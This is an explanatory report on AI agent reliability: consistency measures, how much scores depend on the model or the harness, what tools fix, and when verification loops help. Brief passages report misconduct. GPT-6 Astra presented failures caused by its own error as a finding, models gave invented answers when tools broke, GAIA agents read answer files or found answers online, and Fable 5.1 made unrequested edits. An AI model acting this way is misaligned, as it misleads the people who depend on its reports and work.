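Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. For example, a capable coding agent asked to add input checks to a login form might start with the web page, the server or the tests, varying from one run to the next, while a weaker model that knows only one approach will repeat it.

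This would fit another of the study's results, that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. The researchers did not test this interpretation separately, and at least two other explanations are possible.

One explanation is that weak models fail consistently. The least accurate agent in the tracker gets 17% of tasks right and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. The least consistent agent, at 0.55, has 50% accuracy. An agent that solves about half of its tasks has more room to vary than one that solves very few, so a model's outcomes could become less consistent for a while as it improves. This wouldn't explain differences in the actions themselves, though.

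The other is the temperature setting. Reasoning models don't let users change it, so they ran at their developers' defaults while the other models ran at zero. This difference could explain some of the extra variation in the more capable models.

Taking different steps each time does no harm if an agent always reaches the right result. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that explores several approaches may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and that consistency is a drawback in a brainstorming tool. Their overall score still goes up when an agent repeats the same actions, but anyone using the measures can leave that part out.

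### How much the result depends on the setup

The study tested 15 models with one harness per benchmark, so its scores describe how the models performed in those harnesses. The GAIA harness had serious faults. An audit by the researchers found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and that many had found copies of the answers online. The harness also lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included one. A bug like this lowers accuracy but raises consistency, because the agent fails every time. These problems affected the earlier results, but the researchers fixed them for the final version.

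The test of tool faults interrupted one call in five, but the model would see a fault in only about 2% of calls. In the published pseudocode, the harness retries an interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so all three retries fail only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). High scores on this measure may therefore reflect the retries more than the models' own handling of faults.

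The raw scores also make reliability seem to lag much further behind accuracy than it did, because reliability had less room to rise. In the table, accuracy rises by 44 percentage points and overall reliability by only 0.12. But even the least accurate group had an average robustness of 0.90, so perfect robustness would have added only 0.03 to its overall score. It is fairer to compare how much each shortfall shrank. The more accurate group's error rate was 66% lower, and its distance from a perfect reliability score was 44% lower.

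Measured this way, some aspects of reliability improved more than accuracy did. The share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule was 79% lower in the more accurate group, and calibration error was 69% lower. Discrimination and consistency lagged behind accuracy, so the evidence supports a narrow claim about those two properties rather than a general claim that reliability stands still while models improve.

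Two benchmarks are also a small sample. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The safety scores depend on judgements by GPT-4o, which is older and weaker than most of the models it evaluated.

### Is reliability just accuracy by another name?

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. One could therefore argue that developers should focus on accuracy and expect reliability to follow.

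Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection in an appendix. They agree that it holds for a perfect model but say this has little practical importance, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on different tasks in every run, while the other may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a developer can find and fix or keep away from the agent.

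The tracker's overall reliability scores support the objection. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the overall score is 0.92, so an agent's accuracy predicts its overall score quite well. This is partly because of how the overall score is calculated. The Brier score makes up a third of it, and an agent that reports 100% confidence on every task gets a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy. The Brier score accounts for about 70% of the difference in overall reliability between the two groups in the table.

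The individual measures are much less redundant, with correlations to accuracy of 0.43 for outcome consistency and 0.53 for discrimination. Two agents in the tracker differ in ways that their similar accuracies (50% and 53%) don't reveal. When the tasks are rephrased, the first loses 4% of its accuracy and the second loses 24%, yet the second is more consistent when the wording stays the same (0.73 compared with 0.55). A company whose customers write their own requests might prefer the first, and one that sends the same standard request every day might prefer the second.

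### A test on real work

The newest model in the tracker came out in May 2026. For models released later that year, the closest evidence is a test by the research group Epoch AI, which tries models on its own staff's work. The test measures the quality of the work rather than how much repeated runs differ.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and was given about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

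In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers graded the models' work against the requirements they would set for a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. But a task passes only if the work meets every requirement, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it.

The second round, in November, included the strongest public models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, at about 82%. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the benchmarks did not predict which would do better work.

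A model can average 82% without finishing any task because, as with long tasks, each added requirement is another chance to fail. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each with 82% probability, it would meet all of them about 2% of the time.

Models did better on clearly defined work. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

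The remaining weaknesses were mostly in judgement. On research tasks in November, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. In a pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

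That error is hard to catch because the agent had evidence of its own mistake and misread it. Models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that a model reviewing its own results would miss some of the problems that Epoch's staff found.

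## How much depends on the model and how much on the software around it?

Researchers can separate the effects of the model and the harness on an agent's score by running a crossed experiment, in which every model attempts the same tasks in every harness. The results so far differ widely. On two coding leaderboards, models account for most of the differences between agents, but in several other studies, changing the harness mattered more than changing the model. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compared different models, harnesses and tasks.

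### How a crossed experiment works

Suppose models A and B each run in harnesses X and Y, with these made-up success rates:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| Average | 63% | 71% | 67% |

A variance decomposition splits the differences between the four scores into three parts:

- Model: A's average is 2 points below the overall average and B's is 2 points above, so the average squared difference is 4.
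- Harness: X is 4 points below the overall average and Y is 4 points above, which gives 16.
- Pairing: A is 2 points below average and X is 4 below, so A in X should score 61% if the two effects simply add up. It scores 60%. The other three pairs also miss their predictions by 1 point, which gives 1.

The three parts add up to 21, the variance of the four scores. The model's share is 19% (4/21), the harness's is 76% and the pairing's is 5%. A large pairing share means that some models suit some harnesses much better than others. If each pair runs only once, this share also includes luck.

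### Two coding leaderboards

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) applies a version of this method to 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. After adjusting for how hard each problem is, the analysis attributes 53% of the remaining variance between agents to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pairing of the two.

These figures are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. If A had run only in X and B only in Y, the table above would contain two scores, 60% and 72%, and nobody could tell whether the 12-point gap came from the models or the harnesses.

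Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which each of ten models appeared in at least two harnesses, and each of ten harnesses with at least two models. In this subset, the split was 81% model, 14% harness and 5% pairing. These estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 54% to 93% for models and 2% to 39% for harnesses. The model's share rose mainly because the estimated variance between models was three times as large as in the full set, whereas the variance between harnesses was only about 30% smaller.

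The data for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, are better. More than half of its 55 models appear in several harnesses, and most runs include five attempts at each task. The split was 88% model, 8% harness and 4% the pairing of the two, with a range of 82% to 93% for the model's share.

Bulut also predicted the success rate of each run from other runs that used the same model or the same harness. On Terminal-Bench, when both the model and the harness had appeared in other runs, these predictions were off by an average of 4.1 percentage points. Predictions that ignored the harness and just averaged the same model's other runs were off by 4.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, taking the harness into account didn't make the predictions any more accurate.

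Leaderboard data can't establish cause, because teams choose their models and harnesses together. A team with a good harness may also pay for a better model. Two SWE-bench runs also had faulty files that marked all or most tasks as failures, and including those runs would have raised the pairing variance more than fivefold.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided some of these problems by running the agents themselves, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each of eight models in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its own developer's harness, such as Claude Code for the Claude models. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a range of 45 points between models and 9 points between harnesses, a ratio of 5.2. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano, a very small model, to Claude Opus 4.6, so a large gap between models was to be expected.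 The researchers later selected 82 of the hardest sound tasks to form a smaller benchmark, Harbor-Index.

### Cases where the harness mattered more

*DeltaScience* (2026) tests agents on 65 research tasks in fields such as fusion physics and medicinal chemistry. One model, HY4, scored 38.3 out of 100 in the DSH harness and 27.3 in the CodeBuddy harness, a difference of 11.0 points. Changing the model made less difference. HY4 beat its smaller version, HY4 Flash, by 5.1 points in CodeBuddy and beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 6.0 points in DSH.

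HY4 did better in DSH on all four types of task. The gap was still 8.6 points after the researchers excluded runs that timed out or crashed, so DSH did more than help the agent finish its runs. But the study covers only one pair of harnesses and a few pairs of fairly similar models. GPT-6.2 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 61.3, which is 23 points above HY4's better result. Because neither model ran in the other's harness, we can't tell how much of that gap came from the model.

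The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks, recorded even larger gaps. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness built for programming, but only 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score also dropped 34 points, from 46% to 12%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite these figures to argue that the harness often matters more than the model when leading models of similar ability attempt long tasks.

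They also tested each of three models in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the simplest harness to the most elaborate raised each model's success rate by between 8.5 and 13 percentage points. Changing the model within one harness changed the success rate by at most 5 points. The model accounted for 3% of the variation in their scores, the harness for 88%, and the pairing of the two for 9%, which is almost the reverse of Bulut's result. However, the researchers picked three models with similar scores and designed the harnesses to be very different, which made a large harness share likely.

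A change of harness had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that agents must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it goes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. However, an EconoTimes (2026) article suggests that the two runs also used different reasoning settings.

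The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% only with an adapter for its provider's models. It scored 7.6 points higher than the older model in the standard harness but only 0.1 points higher with the adapter, where there was almost no room left to improve.

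### How one weak model changes the split

Adding a much weaker model, C, to the made-up example changes the shares completely:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| Model C | 21% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 49% | 57% | 53% |

Harness Y is still 8 points better than X on average, and the harness part of the variance is still 16. But C's low scores increase the model part from 4 to about 395. The model's share rises from 19% to 96%, and the harness's share falls from 76% to 4%, though neither harness has changed. Adding a very bad harness would have the opposite effect.

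The same thing happens with real scores. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 everyday work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents. Applying the same calculation to their scores gives these shares, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding:

| Models included | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight strongest | 31% | 28% | 41% |
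| Those eight and Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |

The eight strongest models had average scores of 66 to 71, while Gemma averaged 57. Including Gemma more than doubled the model's share of the variance, although the variance between harnesses hardly changed. The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, did reasonably well in five harnesses and very badly in two, so it increased the share due to the pairing of model and harness. Each pair attempted each task only once, so some of the pairing share is due to luck.

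In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times to measure random variation separately. On average, models accounted for 58% of the variance, harnesses for 12%, particular pairings of model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Here too, the result depended on which models were compared. On questions about long patient histories, changing the harness mattered more than changing the model among three of the models, but less among all five.

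Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the range of models they compared. Bulut analysed SWE-bench runs spanning almost three years, with success rates from 0.4% to 79%, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared three models released within a few months of each other. Current leading models vary much less than the models on a leaderboard, so for a developer choosing among them, the harness may matter more than Bulut's shares suggest.

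### The split depends on the task

Even with the same models and harnesses, the split can change from one benchmark to another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in four harnesses, with four attempts at each task. Their average scores give these shares:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Service requests over several turns | 86% | 3% | 11% |
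| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench (45 tasks) | Fixing software | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench | Planning with a long history | 9% | 67% | 23% |

On LOCA-Bench, all four models did best in the Codex harness. MiniMax M3 scored 87% there, ahead of GPT-5.5's 76%, but only 13% in another harness called Pi.

On the SWE-bench tasks, which model did better depended on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 36% to MiniMax M3's 31% in Codex, but 32% to MiniMax M3's 63% in OpenCode. A developer who tested them only in Codex would have picked the model that did much worse in OpenCode.

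### Why a share doesn't predict the next gain

The harness matters more on Terminal-Bench than its 8% share suggests, because the share is based on squared differences, which make small effects look even smaller. Bulut's estimates imply that, for an agent that succeeds half the time, switching to a model one standard deviation better would raise its success rate to about 82%, while switching to a harness one standard deviation better would raise it to about 62%. The harness's gain of 12 percentage points is smaller, but many developers would still find it useful.

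A share also describes the agents in the experiment rather than the options open to a particular developer. In the made-up example, a developer using model A in harness X would gain 10 points by changing the harness and 6 by changing to model B. Adding model C to the table raises the model's share to 96% but changes neither gain.

A component that works equally well in every harness adds nothing to the harness share, however useful it is. Wang and colleagues tested such components by building a simple harness with parts they could switch off. One part summarises older history when a task gets long. Without it, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B on hospital web tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. They had set the limit low so that the summaries would matter, and the effect would be smaller at the model's normal limit.

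A large pairing share doesn't guarantee much benefit from matching harnesses to models, either. *Harness-Bench* picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, the average score changed by at most 0.14 points. The share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, so matching helped more for users who need complete results.

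The shares also don't include cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness cost about $0.95 per task and completed 25% of tasks in full, while OpenClaw cost $0.32 and completed 31%.

### What a harness includes besides checks

A large harness effect could come from the prompts, tools, memory or retries, so it is not evidence that checking a model's work prevents errors.

Some harnesses deliver answers more often than others. In Wang and colleagues' tests on medical calculations and patient histories, the same model's answer rate differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by just 2 to 6 points.

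The names of tools can also matter. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65 points in OpenCode but only 26 in Goose. The researchers inspected 261 of its runs in each harness and found 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't have. All but one were for a file-reading tool called "read" or "read_file". OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose the model has to read files through the command line. Other models adapted, but Qwen often didn't.

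Displaying a plan on every turn helped one model much more than another. When Wang and colleagues removed the plan, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the hospital web tasks fell from 18% to roughly zero, and the model stopped after far fewer turns. Qwen3.6-35B did just as well without the plan.

The most elaborate harness in the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues included checks on the model's work, and its success rates were 1.5 to 9 percentage points higher than the middle harness's. But it also added a way to detect repeated actions and return to an earlier state, so measuring the effect of the checks alone would require an experiment that changes nothing else in the harness. The middle harness had no such checks, and it still did 3.5 to 7 points better than the simplest one because it shortened the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls.

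## Which errors do tools remove?

A tool lets software do part of a task that the model would otherwise do from its own knowledge. Tools help most when a program can compute the answer or a record already contains it. They help much less with working out what a task requires, and they can introduce new errors, such as a call with the wrong argument.

### Three ways a tool prevents an error

Code can compute what a model would otherwise estimate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to count the heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen) in the molecule C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br. The answer is ten: eight carbons and two bromines. Without a tool, the model has to work through the string and keep count, and a single slip makes the answer wrong. With one, the process is:

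1. The model writes a call to the heavy-atom counter.
2. A chemistry program reads the molecule and returns 10.
3. The model picks the option that says 10.

The researchers worded the instructions in five ways. With four of them, the model called the tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, it counted in prose until it reached its text limit and got the answer wrong.

Search lets a model look up facts it would otherwise have to recall. Suppose a user asks when a little-known nineteenth-century botanist was born. Without search, the model gives a year that fits what it learned in training. If the fact was rare there, the year may be wrong, and nothing in the sentence marks it as a guess. With search, the model looks up the name, opens a biography and copies the year. The answer then depends on whether the model found the right botanist and whether the page is accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5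 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, relying on recall without web access, answered 55% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test correctly and 40% incorrectly.

A query shows the actual state of a file or database. Better training can improve a model's arithmetic and memory, but the model still has to look up whether a shop refunded a particular charge this morning, or what is in code it has never seen. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) gave models a bug report and asked which functions in the software needed changing. Qwen3-32B identified them in 16% of tasks from the report alone, and in 29% when it could also search and read the files.

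### Factual errors with and without browsing

OpenAI measured factual errors in long answers by having its older model o3 split each answer into claims and check them on the web. The table shows the share of claims that were wrong, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Browsing | Broad concepts | Specific people, places and things | Biographies |
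|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Off | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | On | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of details that a model may have seen only rarely. It removed about three quarters of the errors that gpt-5-thinking and o3 made there, but only a quarter of o3's errors about broad concepts. On all three tests, switching from o3 to the newer gpt-5-thinking without browsing removed more errors than giving o3 browsing did.

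These rates may make browsing look slightly better than it is, because if a model copies a mistake from a web page, o3 may find the same page and accept the claim.

Some serious errors also remain in ordinary use when models can browse. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major factual error in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22% of o3's, on prompts representative of real conversations.

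### Benchmark scores with and without code

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares scores with and without tools. On the three visual benchmarks, the tools let the model crop images and run code on the file.

| Benchmark | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Reading specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
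| BenchCAD | Writing code that recreates a 3D part from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| ArXivMath | Solving research-level mathematics problems | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GDP.pdf | Answering professional questions about documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The BenchCAD score measures how much the model's shape overlaps with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The gain on ArXivMath was five more correct answers in 196 attempts. GDP.pdf had more room for improvement, but tools made no difference, perhaps because the model could already read the documents and its remaining mistakes had other causes.

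Tools can also change how models compare. On Chartography, Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by 3 with them. On BenchCAD, Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored almost the same without tools (0.376 and 0.366), but Opus 5 scored much higher with them (0.821 to 0.675). A test without tools can therefore be a poor guide to which model will work best in an agent.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, tools helped less. With tools, GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.4% to 52.2%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 49.8% to 57.9%, and Claude Mythos 5's from 59.0% to 64.5%, according to developers' figures collected by R&D World (2026). Tools removed between 13% and 18% of each model's errors. Some of that gain could come from models finding the exam's answers online. In its tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and counted answers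 as wrong if they came from such sources.

### When tools lower accuracy

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters in five subjects. These are the averages across the six:

| Subject | Reasoning without tools | With tools | What the tools return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53% | 92% | The answer |
| Graphs (networks of points) | 88% | 94% | The answer |
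| Music notation | 43% | 55% | The answer to some questions |
| Financial tables | 70% | 53% | Rows, columns and calculations |
| Mathematics | 77% | 68% | Calculations and solved equations |

Accuracy rose where a program could answer the question and fell where the model still had to choose and combine several results. The researchers also replaced the tools with dummies that always returned "no information". Average accuracy was then 45% on tables and 65% on mathematics. Making tool calls therefore lowered these models' accuracy more than the information from the tools raised it. The models had to write calls as plain text within a fixed length limit, and newer models with more training in tool use may lose much less accuracy.

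Tools can also make an agent's errors less frequent but larger. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to locate historical plots of land. With tools, the share of answers within 5 km of the right place rose from 5% to 14%, but the share within 25 km fell from 49% to 33%, and the average error grew from 28.5 to 37.2 km. A lookup would give an almost exact answer if it matched the right place name, but could be far off if it matched the wrong one. Tools reduced the average error of another model, o4-mini, from 41.7 to 37.7 km.

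### A small model with tools against a larger one without

If tools supply what small models lack, a small model with tools might replace a large one. Bellam tested this on 500 software tasks, running each five times. A model could list up to ten locations in the code, and it succeeded if they included every function that the real fix had changed. All models could search text and read files. The extra tools were a search by meaning and a map of how parts of the code connect.

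| Model | Basic tools | With extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The extra tools almost doubled the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model, but it still scored below the 32-billion-parameter model without them. On a larger set of 1,250 tasks, the gap was 4.6 percentage points. The gap also varied with the prompt and nearly disappeared under one alternative wording. The 14-billion-parameter model with extra tools beat the largest model without them, but the two had scored almost the same before the tools were added.

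The models answered without reasoning at length first. When Bellam turned reasoning on, the smallest model in the table gained only 5 points from the extra tools instead of 10.

The large model gained less because it usually found the right code anyway. Basic tools displayed that code in 63% of its runs, compared with 37% for the 4-billion-parameter model. But small models were worse at recognising and using the right code when they saw it, which better search can't fix. When Bellam inserted a search result containing the right code, success rose by 21 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, 16 for the 4-billion one and only 7 for a 1.7-billion one.

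A small model with a tool is more likely to outperform a larger model without one when the tool returns the fact itself. In OpenAI's biography test, gpt-5-thinking-nano made fewer errors with browsing (2.1%) than the larger gpt-5-thinking made without it (3.7%). In the same comparison on specific people, places and things, the larger model made fewer errors (1.4% to nano's 1.9%).

### Errors that tools introduce

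A tool is no help if the agent doesn't call it. In the molecule tests, Phi-4 scored 75% when it had to decide whether to call a tool, and 98% when the researchers put the tool's result in the prompt. If a task always needs a certain lookup, the developer can have the harness run it automatically.

Agents also sometimes pick the wrong tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right one 83.3% of the time on the single-turn part of the RoTBench benchmark. Tool names cause some of these errors. Changing them to names the model is more likely to generate improved the much smaller Ministral-8B by 8.5% on the same test.

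A call to the right tool can still contain the wrong arguments. On a strict test of calls to programming interfaces, *Meta-Tool* (2026) reports 38% accuracy both for GPT-5 and for a 3-billion-parameter model with carefully designed examples in its prompt. Strict matching can reject a call that would have worked, so the 62% failure rate probably overstates the rate of harmful errors. Wrong arguments are dangerous because the software may execute them without reporting an error (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, *Proxy Confidence*, 2026). For example, a refund call that names charge C1 instead of C2 is still valid, so the software may refund the wrong charge.

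An agent can misread a correct tool result. If a payment tool returns 4999 in cents, an agent that assumes dollars will report $4,999 instead of $49.99. GPT-6 Astra made a subtler mistake of this kind in Epoch's pilot experiment, when it mistook failures caused by its own text limit for a finding about the models.

A tool's result may be false. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's music tool was right on only 63% of questions about the key of a piece, and the models did 4 to 10 points worse with it than when they answered directly. When Bellam made the extra tools return random code, most models did about as well as with basic tools, but two small ones did 2 and 4 points worse. An agent that trusts an inaccurate web page has the same problem, and opening a second page won't help if both pages copied the mistake from one source.

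Finally, a tool can break. OpenAI tested models on browsing tasks with broken tools and measured how often they gave deceptive answers, such as invented information. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded in training for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. Both models had broken tools, so the improvement came from the model.

### Vercel's two tools

A widely repeated example suggests that agents do better with fewer tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe it as a cut from 15 tools to 2 that raised success from 80% to 100%. The example comes from *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* by Vercel, a web hosting company whose agent answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries.

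The percentages come from five test queries. The old agent got four right and the new one got all five. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would get all five right in about a third of such tests, so the result is very weak evidence of better accuracy. The code in the post lists 17 tools before the change, not 15.

The savings were larger. Average time per query fell from 275 to 77 seconds, and average text processed fell from about 102,000 to 61,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The step counts are inconsistent, though. Vercel says the old agent averaged about 12 steps over five queries, but also that one query took 100 steps, which would make the average at least 20.

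Besides cutting the agent's tools to two, Vercel removed most of its instructions and gave it direct access to the files that describe the data. One of the remaining tools runs any command, so the agent could still search and read those files. Vercel says replacing many narrow tools with this general one worked only because the files were clear and well organised.

In another experiment, reported in *InData* (2025), large models did better with 100 data-analysis tools than with only those used in a known solution to each question. The full set may have allowed other solutions. If so, cutting tools could remove useful options as well as distractions.

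### What tools can't remove

If an agent misunderstands the goal, a tool will help it carry out the wrong task accurately. Anthropic found an example in FrontierCode, which tests whether code changes are ready to merge into a project. When Fable 5.1 reasoned for longer, it fixed more of the problems but also made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. The benchmark counts any change outside the task as a failure, so the overall score fell. Instructing the model to be brief reduced these changes.

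Tools also can't make up for an action the agent never considers, such as sending the notice that should follow a refund. Zhao, Pandey and Misra found that their method of scoring individual tool calls failed on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, because most failures there were omitted actions, which left no bad call to detect.

Access to many tools doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish the work. Toolathlon offers more than 600 tools in 32 applications. Fable 5.1 succeeded in all three attempts on 73% of the tasks and failed all three on 18.5%, so most of its failures recurred. Anthropic doesn't break the failures down by cause, but some were safety refusals. On AutomationBench, where an agent has to find the right functions, follow company policies and ignore planted distractions, the same model completed 31.4% of workflows.

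### Using a tool to act or to check

An agent can use the same tool to do a task or to check it. If it adds up three charges with a calculator and refunds the total, the calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes but doesn't stop the agent from entering the wrong charge. The agent can check a total it already has by recalculating it from the original records, and a mismatch means something is wrong. Repeating the calculation with the same wrong charge wouldn't expose the error, because the total would be the same.

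Comparisons with and without tools often don't separate the mistakes that tools prevent from those they help the model find and correct. On BenchCAD, tools let the model inspect its work while building a part, and Anthropic notes that scores rose substantially with more computation, especially when the model could make these visual checks. Some of the near doubling in Fable 5.1's score therefore probably came from finding and correcting mistakes.

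## When does checking and correcting reduce errors?

Checking reduces errors only if it leads the agent to fix more mistakes than it introduces. This depends on the agent as well as the checker, because an agent that is rarely wrong has few mistakes to fix and can still spoil correct work. Measured gains vary widely. Recalculating an agent's spreadsheets added 1.5 percentage points in one company's test, while searching for evidence against each proposed action added 26 points in another experiment.

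### The four stages of a loop

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, divides a verification loop into four stages. Suppose an agent has to add up a column of invoices in a spreadsheet, and one cell holds its amount as text, which a sum formula skips. The loop would go like this:

1. **Execute.** The agent writes the formula and saves the file.
2. **Observe.** A separate program recalculates the sheet and reads back the total, $1,150.
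3. **Compare.** A checker compares the total with the request, which lists invoices worth $1,200, and flags the difference.
4. **Correct.** The agent turns the text into a number. The loop then returns to stage 2, and the agent delivers the file once the total is right.

Dastidar considers the second stage the most important, because many defects are invisible to the process that produced them. In his study, the agent edits spreadsheets with a software library that stores formulas without calculating them. The formula will look fine every time the agent rereads it, and the $1,150 appears only when another program opens the file.

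This order works when the agent can revise its work before delivering it. A refund is harder to reverse, so the checker has to examine the proposed refund call and the customer's records before the call runs, instead of examining the result.

### Why the same checker can help one model and harm another

Four rates describe a loop:

- c, the catch rate, is the chance that the checker flags a wrong step.
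- r, the fix rate, is the chance that the agent repairs a wrong step once the checker has flagged it.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the chance that the checker flags a correct step.
- b, the breakage rate, is the chance that a needless correction breaks a correct step.

If the model gets a step right with probability p, the step can end up correct in two ways. It may be right at first and survive the check, which has probability p(1 − fb). Or it may be wrong, and the checker catches it and the agent repairs it, which has probability (1 − p)cr. Step accuracy after checking is the sum:

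- p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Take a checker with c = 0.5, r = 0.75, f = 0.05 and b = 0.2. For a model with 95% step accuracy,

- p' = 0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.2) + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.959

Its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 60% to 66%. For a model with 99% step accuracy, the same calculation gives p' = 0.984, so its chance of finishing ten steps falls from 90% to 85%.

Counting what happens over 20,000 steps shows why:

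| | Model at 95% | Model at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong steps caught | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong steps repaired | 375 | 75 |
| Correct steps | 19,000 | 19,800 |
| False alarms | 950 | 990 |
| Correct steps broken | 190 | 198 |
| Net change in correct steps | +185 | −123 |

Both models get most steps right, so the checker raises about the same number of false alarms for each. But the better model makes only a fifth as many errors, so the checker has far fewer to correct. About a third of the flags on the weaker model's work point to a real error, compared with 9% for the better model.

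The loop helps if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. With these rates, that is true only when step accuracy is below 97.4%. For the loop to help the 99% model, the checker's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 1.9%, and for a 99.9% model it would have to be below 0.19%. A developer could also reduce the breakage rate, for example by having the agent confirm a flag against the records before changing anything.

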